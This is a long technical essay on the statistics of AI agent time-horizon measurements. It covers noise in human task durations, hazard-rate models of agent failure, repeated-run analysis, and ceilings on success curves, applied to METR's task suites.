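Barry estimated the noise in two ways. For tasks that several people had completed, he compared their times, treating each as the true length multiplied by a random error. For tasks with both an expert's estimate and measured times, he compared the estimate with the measurements. About 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4. On the natural log scale, the standard deviations are 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging three successful attempts reduces the standard deviation to 0.45.

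The errors may be worse than this. In his comments on Moss's post, Barry recalled hearing that for some tasks only 60% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the measured average, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 implies 70%. Tomas Korenblit, who later added a layer for timing errors to Moss's model, found that the errors in measured times also have heavier tails than Barry's lognormal distribution, and that a Student t distribution fitted them much better. However, raising the assumed noise in the estimates to match the 60% figure changed his results little.

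Barry's noise figures allow a rough test of his explanation for Moss's spread. Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to a variance of 2.4 in log time. The error variance is 1.1 for an estimated human time and 0.2 to 0.3 for a time based on two or three attempts. Averaged over the TH1.1 suite, errors in human times would account for about a fifth of Moss's variance, and removing them would reduce the spread to a factor of about 4. Estimated times are therefore probably not the main source of the spread over the whole suite. On the longest tasks, nearly all of which have only estimates, errors could account for close to half of the variance.

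### What noise does to the horizons

Noise in the listed task times flattens the curve, as variation in difficulty does, but it can also move the 50% horizon. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. An agent that passes half of the tasks listed at 15 hours may therefore be passing tasks that take people much less time.

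Suppose that true human times are centred on 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.5 on the log scale, and that every listed time has as much error as an estimated one. Tasks listed at nearly 15 hours would then have a true length of about 8 hours on average, so an agent with a true 50% horizon of 8 hours would appear to have one of nearly 15 hours. The bias in METR's data should be smaller because many tasks have measured times. For agents with horizons below the centre of the suite, the bias makes the estimated horizon too short.

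The fit usually underestimates the 80% horizon. If METR lists a long task as short, an agent may fail it where the curve predicts near-certain success, and such failures strongly affect the fit. A short task listed as long has less effect.

Even so, errors in task durations must be large to make the curve very flat. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, reports a slope only a quarter as steep as METR's on a broad range of work tasks. To test whether errors in task durations could explain the difference, Mertens and colleagues started from the slope that Kwa and colleagues had reported and added random errors to the durations behind 60,845 evaluations. The slope fell to their own value only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, which they considered implausibly large. Barry's figures for METR's tasks imply smaller median errors, a factor of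 about 1.7 for a single human attempt and 2 for an estimate.

In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the human times had little effect on the results in METR's early checks. He also relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated times of long tasks could distort the apparent speed-up in progress in 2025.

### Correcting for the noise

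Barry first tried capping every human time at 8 hours, reasoning that several tasks probably take at least that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10–15% and affected 80% horizons less. Some 50% horizons stayed above 8 hours, so large overestimates of the time long tasks take can't be the only reason for horizons that long.

He then used simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), which measures how the horizon responds to extra noise and projects the trend back to none:

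1. Multiply the human times by further random errors, with a variance λ times that of the noise already in the data. Barry created 200 such datasets for each value of λ, leaving the very short SWAA tasks unchanged.
2. Refit the success curve to each dataset, and fit the ratio of the new horizon to the original with the formula exp(gλ), where g measures how fast the horizon changes with noise.
3. Set λ = −1, which corresponds to removing the original noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−g).

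For Claude Opus 4.6, Barry combined this correction with several success curves. He also repeated the analysis without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, because the agent did unusually well on some of them. Each percentage is the change from the uncorrected horizon for the same curve and tasks.

| Curve | 50% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks |
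|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min (−26%) | 1 h 1 min (+19%) |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min (−26%) | 1 h 11 min (+22%) |
| Logistic with one slope for all agents | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min (−3%) | 1 h 3 min (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min (−30%) | 1 h 7 min (+20%) |
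| LOESS | none | 1 h 23 min (+23%) | none | 1 h 7 min (+22%) |

LOESS has no corrected 50% horizon because some of its fits to the noisier data never crossed 50%.

The correction brings the curves closer together. On the full suite, the four 50% horizons ranged from about 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours before the correction, and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it. The version with one slope for all agents changes least. In that version, noise can't flatten a single agent's curve, which probably matters most for an agent like Claude Opus 4.6, with few tasks beyond its horizon to constrain its curve.

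For the standard logistic curve, the corrected horizons imply a slope of about 0.77 instead of 0.60. The 99% horizon would rise from 19 seconds to about 70, which is about the same change as replacing the logit with a probit would produce. Anyone inferring the right link from failures on easy tasks therefore also has to allow for errors in the human times.

Barry warns against relying heavily on these numbers. SIMEX needs the amount and form of the noise as inputs, and it extrapolates to a noise level at which there are no data. When he added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by between 0 and 150% (a 95% range). For the best agents, he could not rule out a correction that lowers the 50% horizon by as much as 60%, or one that raises the 80% horizon by as much as 50%. For agents before Claude Opus 4.5, noise made little difference to the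 50% horizon but consistently lowered the 80% horizon.

Zhao also points out that SIMEX assumes classical error, in which the listed time scatters around the true one. With Berkson error, the true time scatters around the listed one, as might happen if an expert gave the same round figure to tasks that take different times. Symmetric Berkson error flattens the curve without moving the 50% horizon. Adding noise still produces a rising trend, so SIMEX over-corrects, and the over-correction can't be detected from the trend.

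In Zhao's example, with noise of the size Barry estimated, the over-correction was 5.5% for single human attempts and 9.9% for expert estimates. These percentages apply to a measure of agreement between repeated runs, so they don't carry over to horizons. But if the errors in METR's long tasks are mostly Berkson errors, the uncorrected 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 may be closer to the truth than the corrected 7 hours 38 minutes.

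## Do agents fail at a steady, falling or rising rate during a task?

The main argument for an asymmetric success curve comes from survival analysis, which is built around the hazard. For an AI agent, the hazard is the rate of failure at a given point in a task among attempts that have not yet failed. If we knew how the hazard changes during a task, we could derive the success curve instead of choosing one for convenience. Several researchers have tried the reverse, inferring the hazard from METR's success rates. They disagree about whether it is constant, falling or rising, and about whether it can be inferred from METR's curves at all.

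### A constant hazard

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, a constant hazard. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a human would need, however fast the agent itself works. Success then falls exponentially with task length:

p = exp(−λt) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here λ is the hazard, and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, so the agent passes half of the tasks of length h and a quarter of those of length 2h.

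Ord's rationale for a constant hazard is that a task is a series of steps and the agent has to get every one right. Suppose an hour-long task has 60 one-minute steps, each with an independent 1% chance of failure. The agent completes the task with probability 0.99^60, or 55%, and a two-hour task of the same kind with probability 0.99^120, or 30%. The steps can differ in length, as long as the agent is as likely to pass one 60-minute task as six 10-minute tasks in a row. A constant hazard would explain why an agent that can do a day's work often can't do two days' work, and would suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

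Because the curve has only one parameter, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon must be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 = 0.322 of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, METR's figures were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon would be about 1/70 of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did.

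Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. He did not compare the fits formally, and he preferred the exponential mainly because it is simpler. More recent agents don't match it so well. An exponential curve puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but in METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 it is only about a tenth.

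Human success rates didn't fit a constant hazard either. Ord read from METR's plot that people succeeded on about 50% of 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give 0.4%. (Ord's own figure is 6.25%, because he halved the success rate each time task length doubled, but under a constant hazard each doubling squares the success rate.) He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The slow decline could instead come from pooling people of different ability, even if each person had a constant hazard.

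Lowering the hazard by some factor at all times lengthens every horizon by the same factor only if the hazard is constant. When the hazard falls during a task, halving it at all times can more than triple the horizons, as it does for the Weibull curve with κ = 0.6. The web version of Ord's paper, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), is therefore wrong to add that the two factors are equal for any survival curve.

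### The case for a falling hazard

Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, exp(−(t/s)^κ), which allows the hazard to change during a task. Its hazard is

(κ/s)(t/s)^(κ−1)

If κ = 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a machine part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first minute.

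Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every agent and for people, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading agents and about 0.37 for people. He took the lower value for people to mean that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while agents keep failing at a higher background rate. He found no correlation between κ and the size of the AI system, although larger systems had a lower hazard overall. He also warned that the estimates rest on little data, and that task length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's suite.

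The value of κ matters a lot away from the 50% horizon. The table shows the Weibull formula's results for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes.

| κ | Change in hazard when elapsed time doubles | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | −7% | 17 minutes | 33 seconds | 1.1% |
| 0.6 | −24% | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |
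| 0.37 | −35% | 2.8 minutes | 0.04 seconds | 22% |

The last row agrees with the human success rates that Ord read from METR's plot, because both are for tasks eight times as long as the horizon (8 hours here, 12 hours for the humans).

The Weibull fitted METR's data no better than METR's log-logistic curve. Hamilton compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The Weibull scored better for seven agents and METR's curve for seven, and METR's curve scored slightly better in a hierarchical version that estimated all the agents together. Hamilton still found the Weibull a more natural account of how agents fail.

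In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The Weibull's better fit alone proved little, he noted, because the Weibull contains the exponential as a special case and must fit at least as well. He was convinced by κ being significantly below 1 for every agent. For most agents he put κ near 0.6, with little change over the years, so nearly all the growth in horizons had come from the other parameter, s. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. This had led him to expect a low κ like a human's, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents.

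Ord and Hamilton both stressed how much the 99% horizon depends on the choice of curve. Ord put the Weibull curve's 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic curve's. Hamilton gave ratios of 10 and 100 at high success levels, but he gives the level as "99.9%" both times, so at least one is a misprint. He may have meant 99% and 99.9%, in which case his ratio of 10 at 99% would roughly agree with Ord's 20.

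These ratios seem too large for curves that agree in the middle. In the earlier worked example for Claude Opus 4.6, the two curves had the same 50% and 80% horizons, and the Weibull's 99% horizon was shorter by a factor of less than 3. If κ is 0.6, a factor of 20 would require a log-logistic slope of about 1.13, and the curves would then differ by a factor of nearly 2 at 80%. In Barry's separate fits of the two curves to Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizons are about 70 and 68 minutes. Ord's broader conclusion, that 99% horizons are very uncertain because the data don't show which curve is right, doesn't depend on the exact factor. Before looking at the data, he slightly favoured the Weibull as more plausible.

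*On Economics of ASI Agents*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, builds on the falling hazard. It treats κ as a property of how current systems are built, which scaling won't improve, and uses it to forecast when long autonomous projects will become affordable. It also argues against dividing a long plan among several agents, because each new agent would start at the high initial hazard. With κ = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, for example, one agent would complete a two-hour task 35% of the time, but two agents doing an hour each would both succeed only 25% of the time. This advice is sound only if the hazard really falls within a task.

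### Why the curve can't show a falling hazard

Zhao objects that success rates on tasks of different lengths can't show how the hazard changes within a task. The paper is a single-author preprint. Zhao discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote the code and drafted the text, and reports personally checking the proofs and results. This objection requires little trust in the paper, because it follows from classical theorems and its simplest case takes one line of calculus.

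Suppose an agent's hazard stays constant during each task, but tasks of every length come in two equally common kinds, one on which its half-life is 15 minutes and one on which it is 4 hours. The agent then passes 73% of 15-minute tasks, 45% of one-hour tasks, 25% of 4-hour tasks and 12.5% of 8-hour tasks. If we read these figures as a survival curve, the hazard starts at about 2.5% per minute and falls to 0.3%. It appears to fall because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind, even though the agent doesn't become more reliable during any task.

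Demographers have long known this effect. Frail people die earlier, which leaves a hardier population behind. Ord had also noted, in a footnote to his 2025 paper, that averaging over tasks with different hazards would make the overall hazard seem to decline.

METR's own curve can arise in exactly this way. Suppose the hazard λ is constant within each task, and varies between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Averaging the agent's chance of success over tasks of length t gives

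p = ∫ e^(−λt) · h e^(−hλ) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

with the integral running over all λ from zero to infinity. This is the log-logistic curve with β = 1. Zhao shows that every log-logistic curve with β ≤ 1 is an average of constant-hazard curves, though the hazards follow a more complicated distribution when β is below 1. The same is true of every Weibull curve with κ ≤ 1. To check whether a log-logistic curve qualifies, compare its horizons: β is at most 1 when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

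Hamilton's estimates are what we would expect if the hazard were constant within each task and some tasks were harder than others. The consistency that persuaded Ord doesn't show that the hazard falls during a task, because variation among tasks would push κ below 1 for every agent. In one of Zhao's simulations, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53 even though the hazard within each task was constant.

The result also weakens Ord's reason for preferring the Weibull, because METR's log-logistic curve can be interpreted in terms of hazards too, and simply so at β = 1. Survival analysis therefore gives little reason to choose the asymmetric Weibull over the symmetric log-logistic. The result also removes the support for the advice against dividing up a task. If the hazard is constant within each task and the two halves of a two-hour task are equally hard, two agents that each do one half succeed exactly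 as often as one agent that does both.

### How much the curve does reveal

To see what the curve leaves open, Zhao lets the hazard change within tasks and lets difficulty vary between them. The resulting statistical model gives task i the success probability

p = exp(−Z (t/s)^k)

where Z is the task's frailty, a number that multiplies the hazard and is larger for harder tasks, and k describes how the hazard changes within a task. If k is above 1 it rises, and if k is below 1 it falls. METR's success curve is the average of p over all values of Z, so its slope mixes the effects of k and of the spread in Z.

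Zhao shows that this model can produce a log-logistic curve with slope β if and only if k ≥ β. Averaging over frailty can only flatten a curve, so the observed slope sets a minimum for k but no maximum. For an agent with β = 0.6, the hazard might fall (k = 0.7), stay constant (k = 1) or rise in proportion to the time elapsed (k = 2). No amount of data on single runs would narrow this down. For a Weibull curve the corresponding bound is k ≥ κ, and Hamilton's estimates are compatible with a rising hazard for every agent.

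The bound is informative when β is above 1, because the hazard must then rise. In Zhao's fits to the older suite, TH1.0, β is above 1 for 15 of 32 agents, including o3 (1.07) and GPT-5 (1.11). In TH1.1, this is true of only one of 20 agents. Most of the estimates Zhao singles out are close to 1, and the paper gives no uncertainty intervals for them, so they are weak evidence on their own.

The choice of curve can strongly affect whether the hazard appears to rise or fall during a task. For a log-logistic curve with GPT-5's slope and a 50% horizon of two hours, the hazard rises until about 16 minutes and then falls. The Weibull curve with the same 50% and 80% horizons has κ = 0.91, so its hazard falls from the start.

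### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task can separate k from the spread in difficulty. Suppose an agent attempts a task twice, and the runs are independent given the task. The chance that both succeed is

p² = exp(−2Z (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of passing once if the task were 2^(1/k) times as long, with the same Z. Averaged over tasks, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k on a base-2 log time axis. Zhao estimates this shift.

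If the hazard is constant, the shift is 1, and passing a one-hour task twice is as hard as passing a two-hour task of the same kind once. If the hazard rises, the second hour of a two-hour task is riskier than the first, so the two-hour task is harder than two separate runs of the one-hour task, and the shift is below 1. If the hazard falls, the shift is above 1.

The next table shows several possibilities for an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 0.8. All of them give exactly the same single-run curve.

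| Hazard within a task | k | Shift (1/k) | Both runs pass a 60-minute task | Single-run task with the same success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 1.25 | 33% | 143 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 36% | 120 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 0.5 | 43% | 85 minutes |
| Rising extremely steeply | approaches infinity | 0 | 50% | 60 minutes |

More agreement between runs means a larger k. Most of METR's sets of repeated runs are unanimous, so we might expect Zhao's method to favour rising hazards. A preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, also suggests rising hazards. It reports that the ordinary 50% horizon in TH1.1 is about 2.4 times the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. Under Zhao's model this ratio equals 4^(1/k), which gives a shift of 0.63.

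The method also works without assuming that hazards within tasks follow a power law. If the average hazard over a whole task never rises as tasks get longer, the shift is at least 1 at every task length. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against both constant and steadily falling hazards, though it doesn't show that the hazard rises throughout the task.

### Results from METR's runs

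Zhao applied the method to the public runs from TH1.0 and TH1.1, keeping only agents with at least two runs on at least 60 tasks. That left 33 agents in TH1.0 and 20 in TH1.1. The confidence intervals come from resampling task families. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests.

The analysis found no sign of falling hazards. Across several hundred combinations of agent and method, no 95% interval for the shift was entirely above 1. Zhao describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence against one.

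The evidence for rising hazards comes from the strongest agents, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated shift in TH1.1 is 0.53 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.93), which corresponds to a k of about 1.9. The table counts how many of these agents have a 95% interval entirely below 1.

| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
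| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, with every task weighted equally | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Only tasks of 4 hours or less | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 |

In TH1.1 the result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, or only tasks with estimated ones. This is partly because smaller sets of tasks give wider intervals, but the estimates also change. Over all eligible agents, the median shift is 0.66 on the full suite, 0.78 on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times.

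Zhao offers two possible explanations but can't confirm either. One is error in the human times. Classical error pushes the shift upwards, so it could explain the high value for estimated times, which are noisier. But it would also make the shift smaller on measured tasks than on the full suite, and it was actually larger.

The other explanation is that the mix of tasks changes with length. The longest tasks in TH1.1 nearly all have estimated times, so the pooled curve is fitted to short tasks of one kind and long tasks of another. This can raise or lower the shift, and could put the pooled value below those for both subsets. If so, part of the apparent rise in hazard comes from how METR assembled the suite. The medians cover somewhat different sets of agents, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

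### Assumptions behind the reanalysis

Several other assumptions could matter as much, and the data can't confirm them. One is that an agent's runs on a task are independent. If runs launched together share a server fault, their outcomes will match more often than those of independent runs, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this problem unless the fault persists across batches. Zhao tested for extra agreement within batches and found none overall, but the test is weak. In simulations with a true excess correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

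Leftover correlation between runs could explain these results only if it were fairly large. For the strongest agents, it would have to be at least 0.26 in TH1.1 and at least 0.57 in TH1.0 to move an agent's estimated shift to 1.

Zhao's model also assumes that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones, whereas Nguyen and Fithian's second model lets the spread change with task length. The estimator is meant to reveal what the success curve can't show, but it still assumes that the average curve has METR's log-logistic shape. Zhao tried a version that requires only a falling curve, but its intervals were too wide to be informative.

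One partial check is to calculate k from three successes instead of two, which should give the same value if the model is right. The two values differed significantly for 5 of 20 agents in TH1.1 and 3 of 31 in TH1.0, more than chance alone would usually produce. Among the strongest agents, they differed significantly in only one of 15 comparisons.

Interpreting k as a change in the failure rate during a task also requires assuming that a task that takes a person an hour behaves like the first hour of a longer task. METR's data can't test this assumption because no agent attempts the same task at two lengths. Without it, k above 1 means only that difficulty for agents rises more than proportionally with the time a task takes a person. For example, an eight-hour task may involve a harder idea from the start.

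The last row of the earlier table shows how much these readings can differ. Suppose an agent has a fixed length limit for each kind of task, always passing tasks up to that limit and always failing longer ones. Repeated runs then always agree, and Zhao's method gives an infinite k. Interpreted as a hazard, this would mean that the agent works perfectly up to some minute and then fails at once. A simpler interpretation is that the agent either knows how to do a task or doesn't. This could explain most of the high agreement between METR's runs.

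The mixture argument against inferring falling hazards is much stronger than the reanalysis's evidence for rising ones. The reanalysis, unlike the mixture argument, relies on counts that depend on one author's largely AI-written code and on assumptions that METR's data can't verify.

### Measuring hazards directly

Experiments that score each step can measure changes in reliability directly instead of inferring them from a success curve. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, measured language models' accuracy at turn 100 of a long task, with different numbers of errors in their record of earlier turns. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models were still susceptible, but the Qwen3 models that reason before they answer were not.

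Self-conditioning raises the hazard only when an agent can make a mistake and still recover. The hazard is measured only over attempts that have not yet failed, so if any single error fails the task, as in Ord's rationale, self-conditioning starts too late to affect it. The experiments also found that accuracy declines as the context gets longer, regardless of any errors in it, and this would raise the hazard whether or not agents can recover from mistakes. It is unclear how far these findings carry over to METR's tasks, particularly for agents that reason before they act.

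Pranay Mahendrakar's preprint *Three Hazards Under One Horizon* (October 2026) tries to reconcile the competing accounts. According to Zhao, it argues that the constant hazard, the step-by-step decline in accuracy and the log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. The hazard could then be constant or rising on individual tasks even if the curve over the whole suite seems to show a falling one. Mahendrakar recommends attempting each task repeatedly and reporting how success rates are distributed across tasks.

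To learn whether agents become more or less reliable as they work, researchers would have to test them on the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests nested versions, where a shorter task is the opening part of a longer one, with repeated runs and deliberately inserted errors. Suppose an agent completes the first 30 minutes of a one-hour task 80% of the time, and the whole task 50% of the time. Once it has completed the first half, its chance of completing the second is 0.5/0.8, or about 63%, so the hazard was higher in the second half. On one task, this might mean only that the second half was harder. The same pattern across many tasks whose halves were equally hard in themselves would be evidence of a rising hazard.

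## What if some tasks are failed or passed whatever their length?

All the success curves so far, whether they come from hazards or from a link function, approach 100% as tasks get shorter and 0% as they get longer. But an agent can fail a three-second task because it garbles its answer or because the answer key is wrong, and it can pass a ten-hour task because the scoring script has a loophole. If such failures are equally common at every task length, they lower the curve's ceiling from 100% to some value d, and such passes likewise raise its floor from 0% to some value c.

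The ceiling matters more than the floor for today's best agents, because METR's suite has many tasks far shorter than their horizons and hardly any far longer.

### The cost of failing an easy task

In METR's fit, each failure lowers the log-likelihood by −ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate the curve predicts. This penalty is 6.9 when p is 99.9%, and it grows without limit as p approaches 100%. With a ceiling of 99.5% on the curve, the penalty can't exceed −ln 0.005, or 5.3.

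To see what this does to the slope, take an agent with a 12-hour horizon that fails one run of a three-second task.

| Slope (β) | Predicted failure rate, no ceiling | Cost of the failure, no ceiling | Cost with a 99.5% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3% | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.007% | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.00006% | 14.4 | 5.3 |

Without a ceiling, the penalty for the failure grows as the curve gets steeper, which pushes the fit towards a shallow slope. With the ceiling, raising the slope from 1 to 1.5 adds almost nothing to the penalty.

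Very short tasks also have more leverage than long ones. For one run with outcome S (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the log-likelihood of METR's curve changes with β at the rate

(S − p) ln(h/t)

For the same agent at a slope of 0.6, this is −9.5 if it fails a three-second task and −0.42 if it fails a six-hour task, so the three-second failure pushes the slope down about 23 times as strongly.

METR's weighting reduces this effect. The fit uses an agent's average result on each task, so one failed run out of eight counts for an eighth of these figures. Tasks from large families also get less weight. The 66 SWAA tasks come from five families, so each task has a weight of about 0.28 if the families are about the same size.

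Even so, a moderate failure rate on easy tasks can make the fit much worse. In his March note for METR, Barry gives the example of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9% success and the agent achieves 90%. The average log loss per run is then 0.69, the same as if the curve had predicted 50%.

A ceiling is one way to limit the effect of unexpected failures on the fit. Another is to replace the log-likelihood, and Barry also tried choosing the curve that minimises the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates. The penalty for a failure is then at most 1, which is four times the penalty at a predicted 50%. Under the log-likelihood, a failure at a predicted 99.9% is penalised ten times as much as one at 50%.

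### Claude Opus 4.6 without its failures on short tasks

To measure the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, Barry counted every run on a task under 15 minutes as a pass, left all the other results alone, and refitted METR's curve. The edited results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. The two new horizons imply a slope of about 0.9, up from 0.6.

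Removing the failures on short tasks makes the curve steeper, which lengthens the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls because logistic regression always fits a curve that predicts the same weighted total of passes as the agent achieved. Steepening the curve raises its predictions for tasks shorter than the horizon and lowers them for longer tasks. Most of METR's tasks are shorter than 12 hours, so for Claude Opus 4.6 the increases outweigh the reductions, and the curve has to move to the left to restore the total.

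For an agent whose horizon is nearer the middle of the suite, the reductions and increases roughly cancel. Barry found that Claude Opus 4.6 was the only agent whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test. The explanation also fits the effect of the penalty on steep slopes that METR removed in March 2026. That penalty had made every curve a little too shallow, and it tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak agents and lengthen those of strong ones.

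The distortion in the horizons probably comes mainly from failures on HCAST tasks of between one and 15 minutes. Tasks of a few seconds have the most leverage, but Barry reports that dropping these SWAA tasks changes the horizons by less than 10%.

He adds a ceiling by multiplying METR's predicted success rate by 0.995. He based this figure on research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of their attempts at trivial tasks, and says he did not consider the exact value carefully. With this ceiling, the uncorrected horizons implied by his noise-corrected results are about 11.2 hours at 50% success and 77 minutes at 80%, compared with 12 hours and 70 minutes without it.

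So a 99.5% ceiling moves the horizons in the same direction as deleting the short failures, but by much less. It can account for only half a percentage point of failures at any length, while METR's fitted curve puts Claude Opus 4.6's failure rate at about 2% on one-minute tasks and 9% on 15-minute tasks. Either the true ceiling is well below 99.5%, or most failures on short tasks have other causes. Plausible causes are that some short tasks are hard for their length and that some long tasks have human times that are too short. Barry's test shows how strongly the failures on short tasks affect the fit, but not why the agent failed.

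### Where a ceiling comes from

An agent that knows the answer can still slip by putting it in the wrong format or submitting too early. Such slips lower the ceiling only if they are equally likely on short and long tasks, as errors in the final submission might be. If the agent could slip at every step, it would have more chances to slip on longer tasks, and the slips would act like a constant hazard.

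Some tasks may be broken or unfair, with missing files, ambiguous instructions or a wrong answer in the key. No agent can pass such a task legitimately. If 2% of the tasks at every length are like this, the ceiling on every agent's success rate is 98%.

Listing the wrong human completion time for a task is a different kind of labelling error. If METR lists a five-hour task as taking ten minutes, weak agents will fail it and strong ones will pass it, so the apparent ceiling rises as agents improve.

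Repeated runs help distinguish an agent's random slips from broken tasks. If an agent slips in 2% of runs, there is a 15% chance that at least one of eight runs on a task will fail, but practically no chance that all eight will. On a broken task, all eight fail, and other agents fail it too.

People don't reach 100% on METR's easiest tasks either. Kwa and colleagues collected 249 human attempts at SWAA tasks, which take seconds, and 236 succeeded. The people were METR employees with relevant expertise, and they failed 5% of the time even after METR had discarded the tasks that more than one person failed. This is at least five times the rate that inspired Barry's ceiling. Some of the failures may have happened because the questions were hard or unclear, so 5% isn't a clean measure of how often people slip.

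Researchers in psychophysics, who study how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, have worked on this problem for decades. They fit S-shaped curves to the share of trials on which an observer detects, say, a faint pattern on a screen. Sometimes the observer blinks and misses a pattern that would otherwise have been obvious. They call this a lapse, and the curve has a lapse rate λ and a guess rate γ:

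ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F is an ordinary S-curve from 0 to 1. In the notation for time horizons, γ is the floor c, and 1 − λ is the ceiling d.

One missed trial can almost halve the fitted slope, as Wichmann and Hill show in *The psychometric function I* (2001). Their example has six blocks of 50 trials in which the observer must choose between two alternatives. At the strongest stimulus, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong. If the fit assumes no lapses, the error cuts the slope at the midpoint of the curve from 1.045 to 0.560. If the fit allows a lapse rate between 0 and 6%, the estimated lapse rate is 1.4% and the slope is 1.062, close to its value before the blink.

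Wichmann and Hill acknowledge that their example may look exaggerated, because they placed the last stimulus far above the others. METR's suite has a similar layout for the best agents, because 66 of its tasks take at most about 30 seconds and these agents have horizons of many hours.

### Horizons when the curve has limits

Solving the item response curve with floor c and ceiling d for human time gives the horizon at success level p:

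t_p = h\* ((d − p)/(p − c))^(1/β)

As before, h\* is the human time at which success is halfway between floor and ceiling. Suppose h\* = 60 minutes, β = 1, and there is no floor. With a ceiling of 95%, the 50% horizon is 60 × 0.45/0.5, or 54 minutes, and the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.15/0.8, or about 11 minutes. Without the ceiling they would be 60 and 15 minutes.

| Ceiling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
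|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 minutes | 15 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 99.5% | 59 minutes | 14.6 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 98% | 58 minutes | 13.5 minutes | 5.3 minutes | none |
| 95% | 54 minutes | 11 minutes | 3.3 minutes | none |
| 90% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes | none | none |
| 80% | 36 minutes | none | none | none |

If the ceiling is 80% or lower, the agent has no 80% horizon, because it never reaches 80% success, however short the task. A ceiling has a larger effect on shallower curves. A 95% ceiling shortens the 80% horizon by 38% when β = 0.6 and by 25% when β = 1.

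Adding a ceiling shortens the 80% horizon in the table but lengthened it in Barry's results, because the table keeps h\* and β fixed while Barry refitted the curve. In the refit, the ceiling accounted for some of the failures on short tasks, so the slope could be steeper. For Claude Opus 4.6, the steeper slope lengthened the 80% horizon by more than the ceiling directly shortened it.

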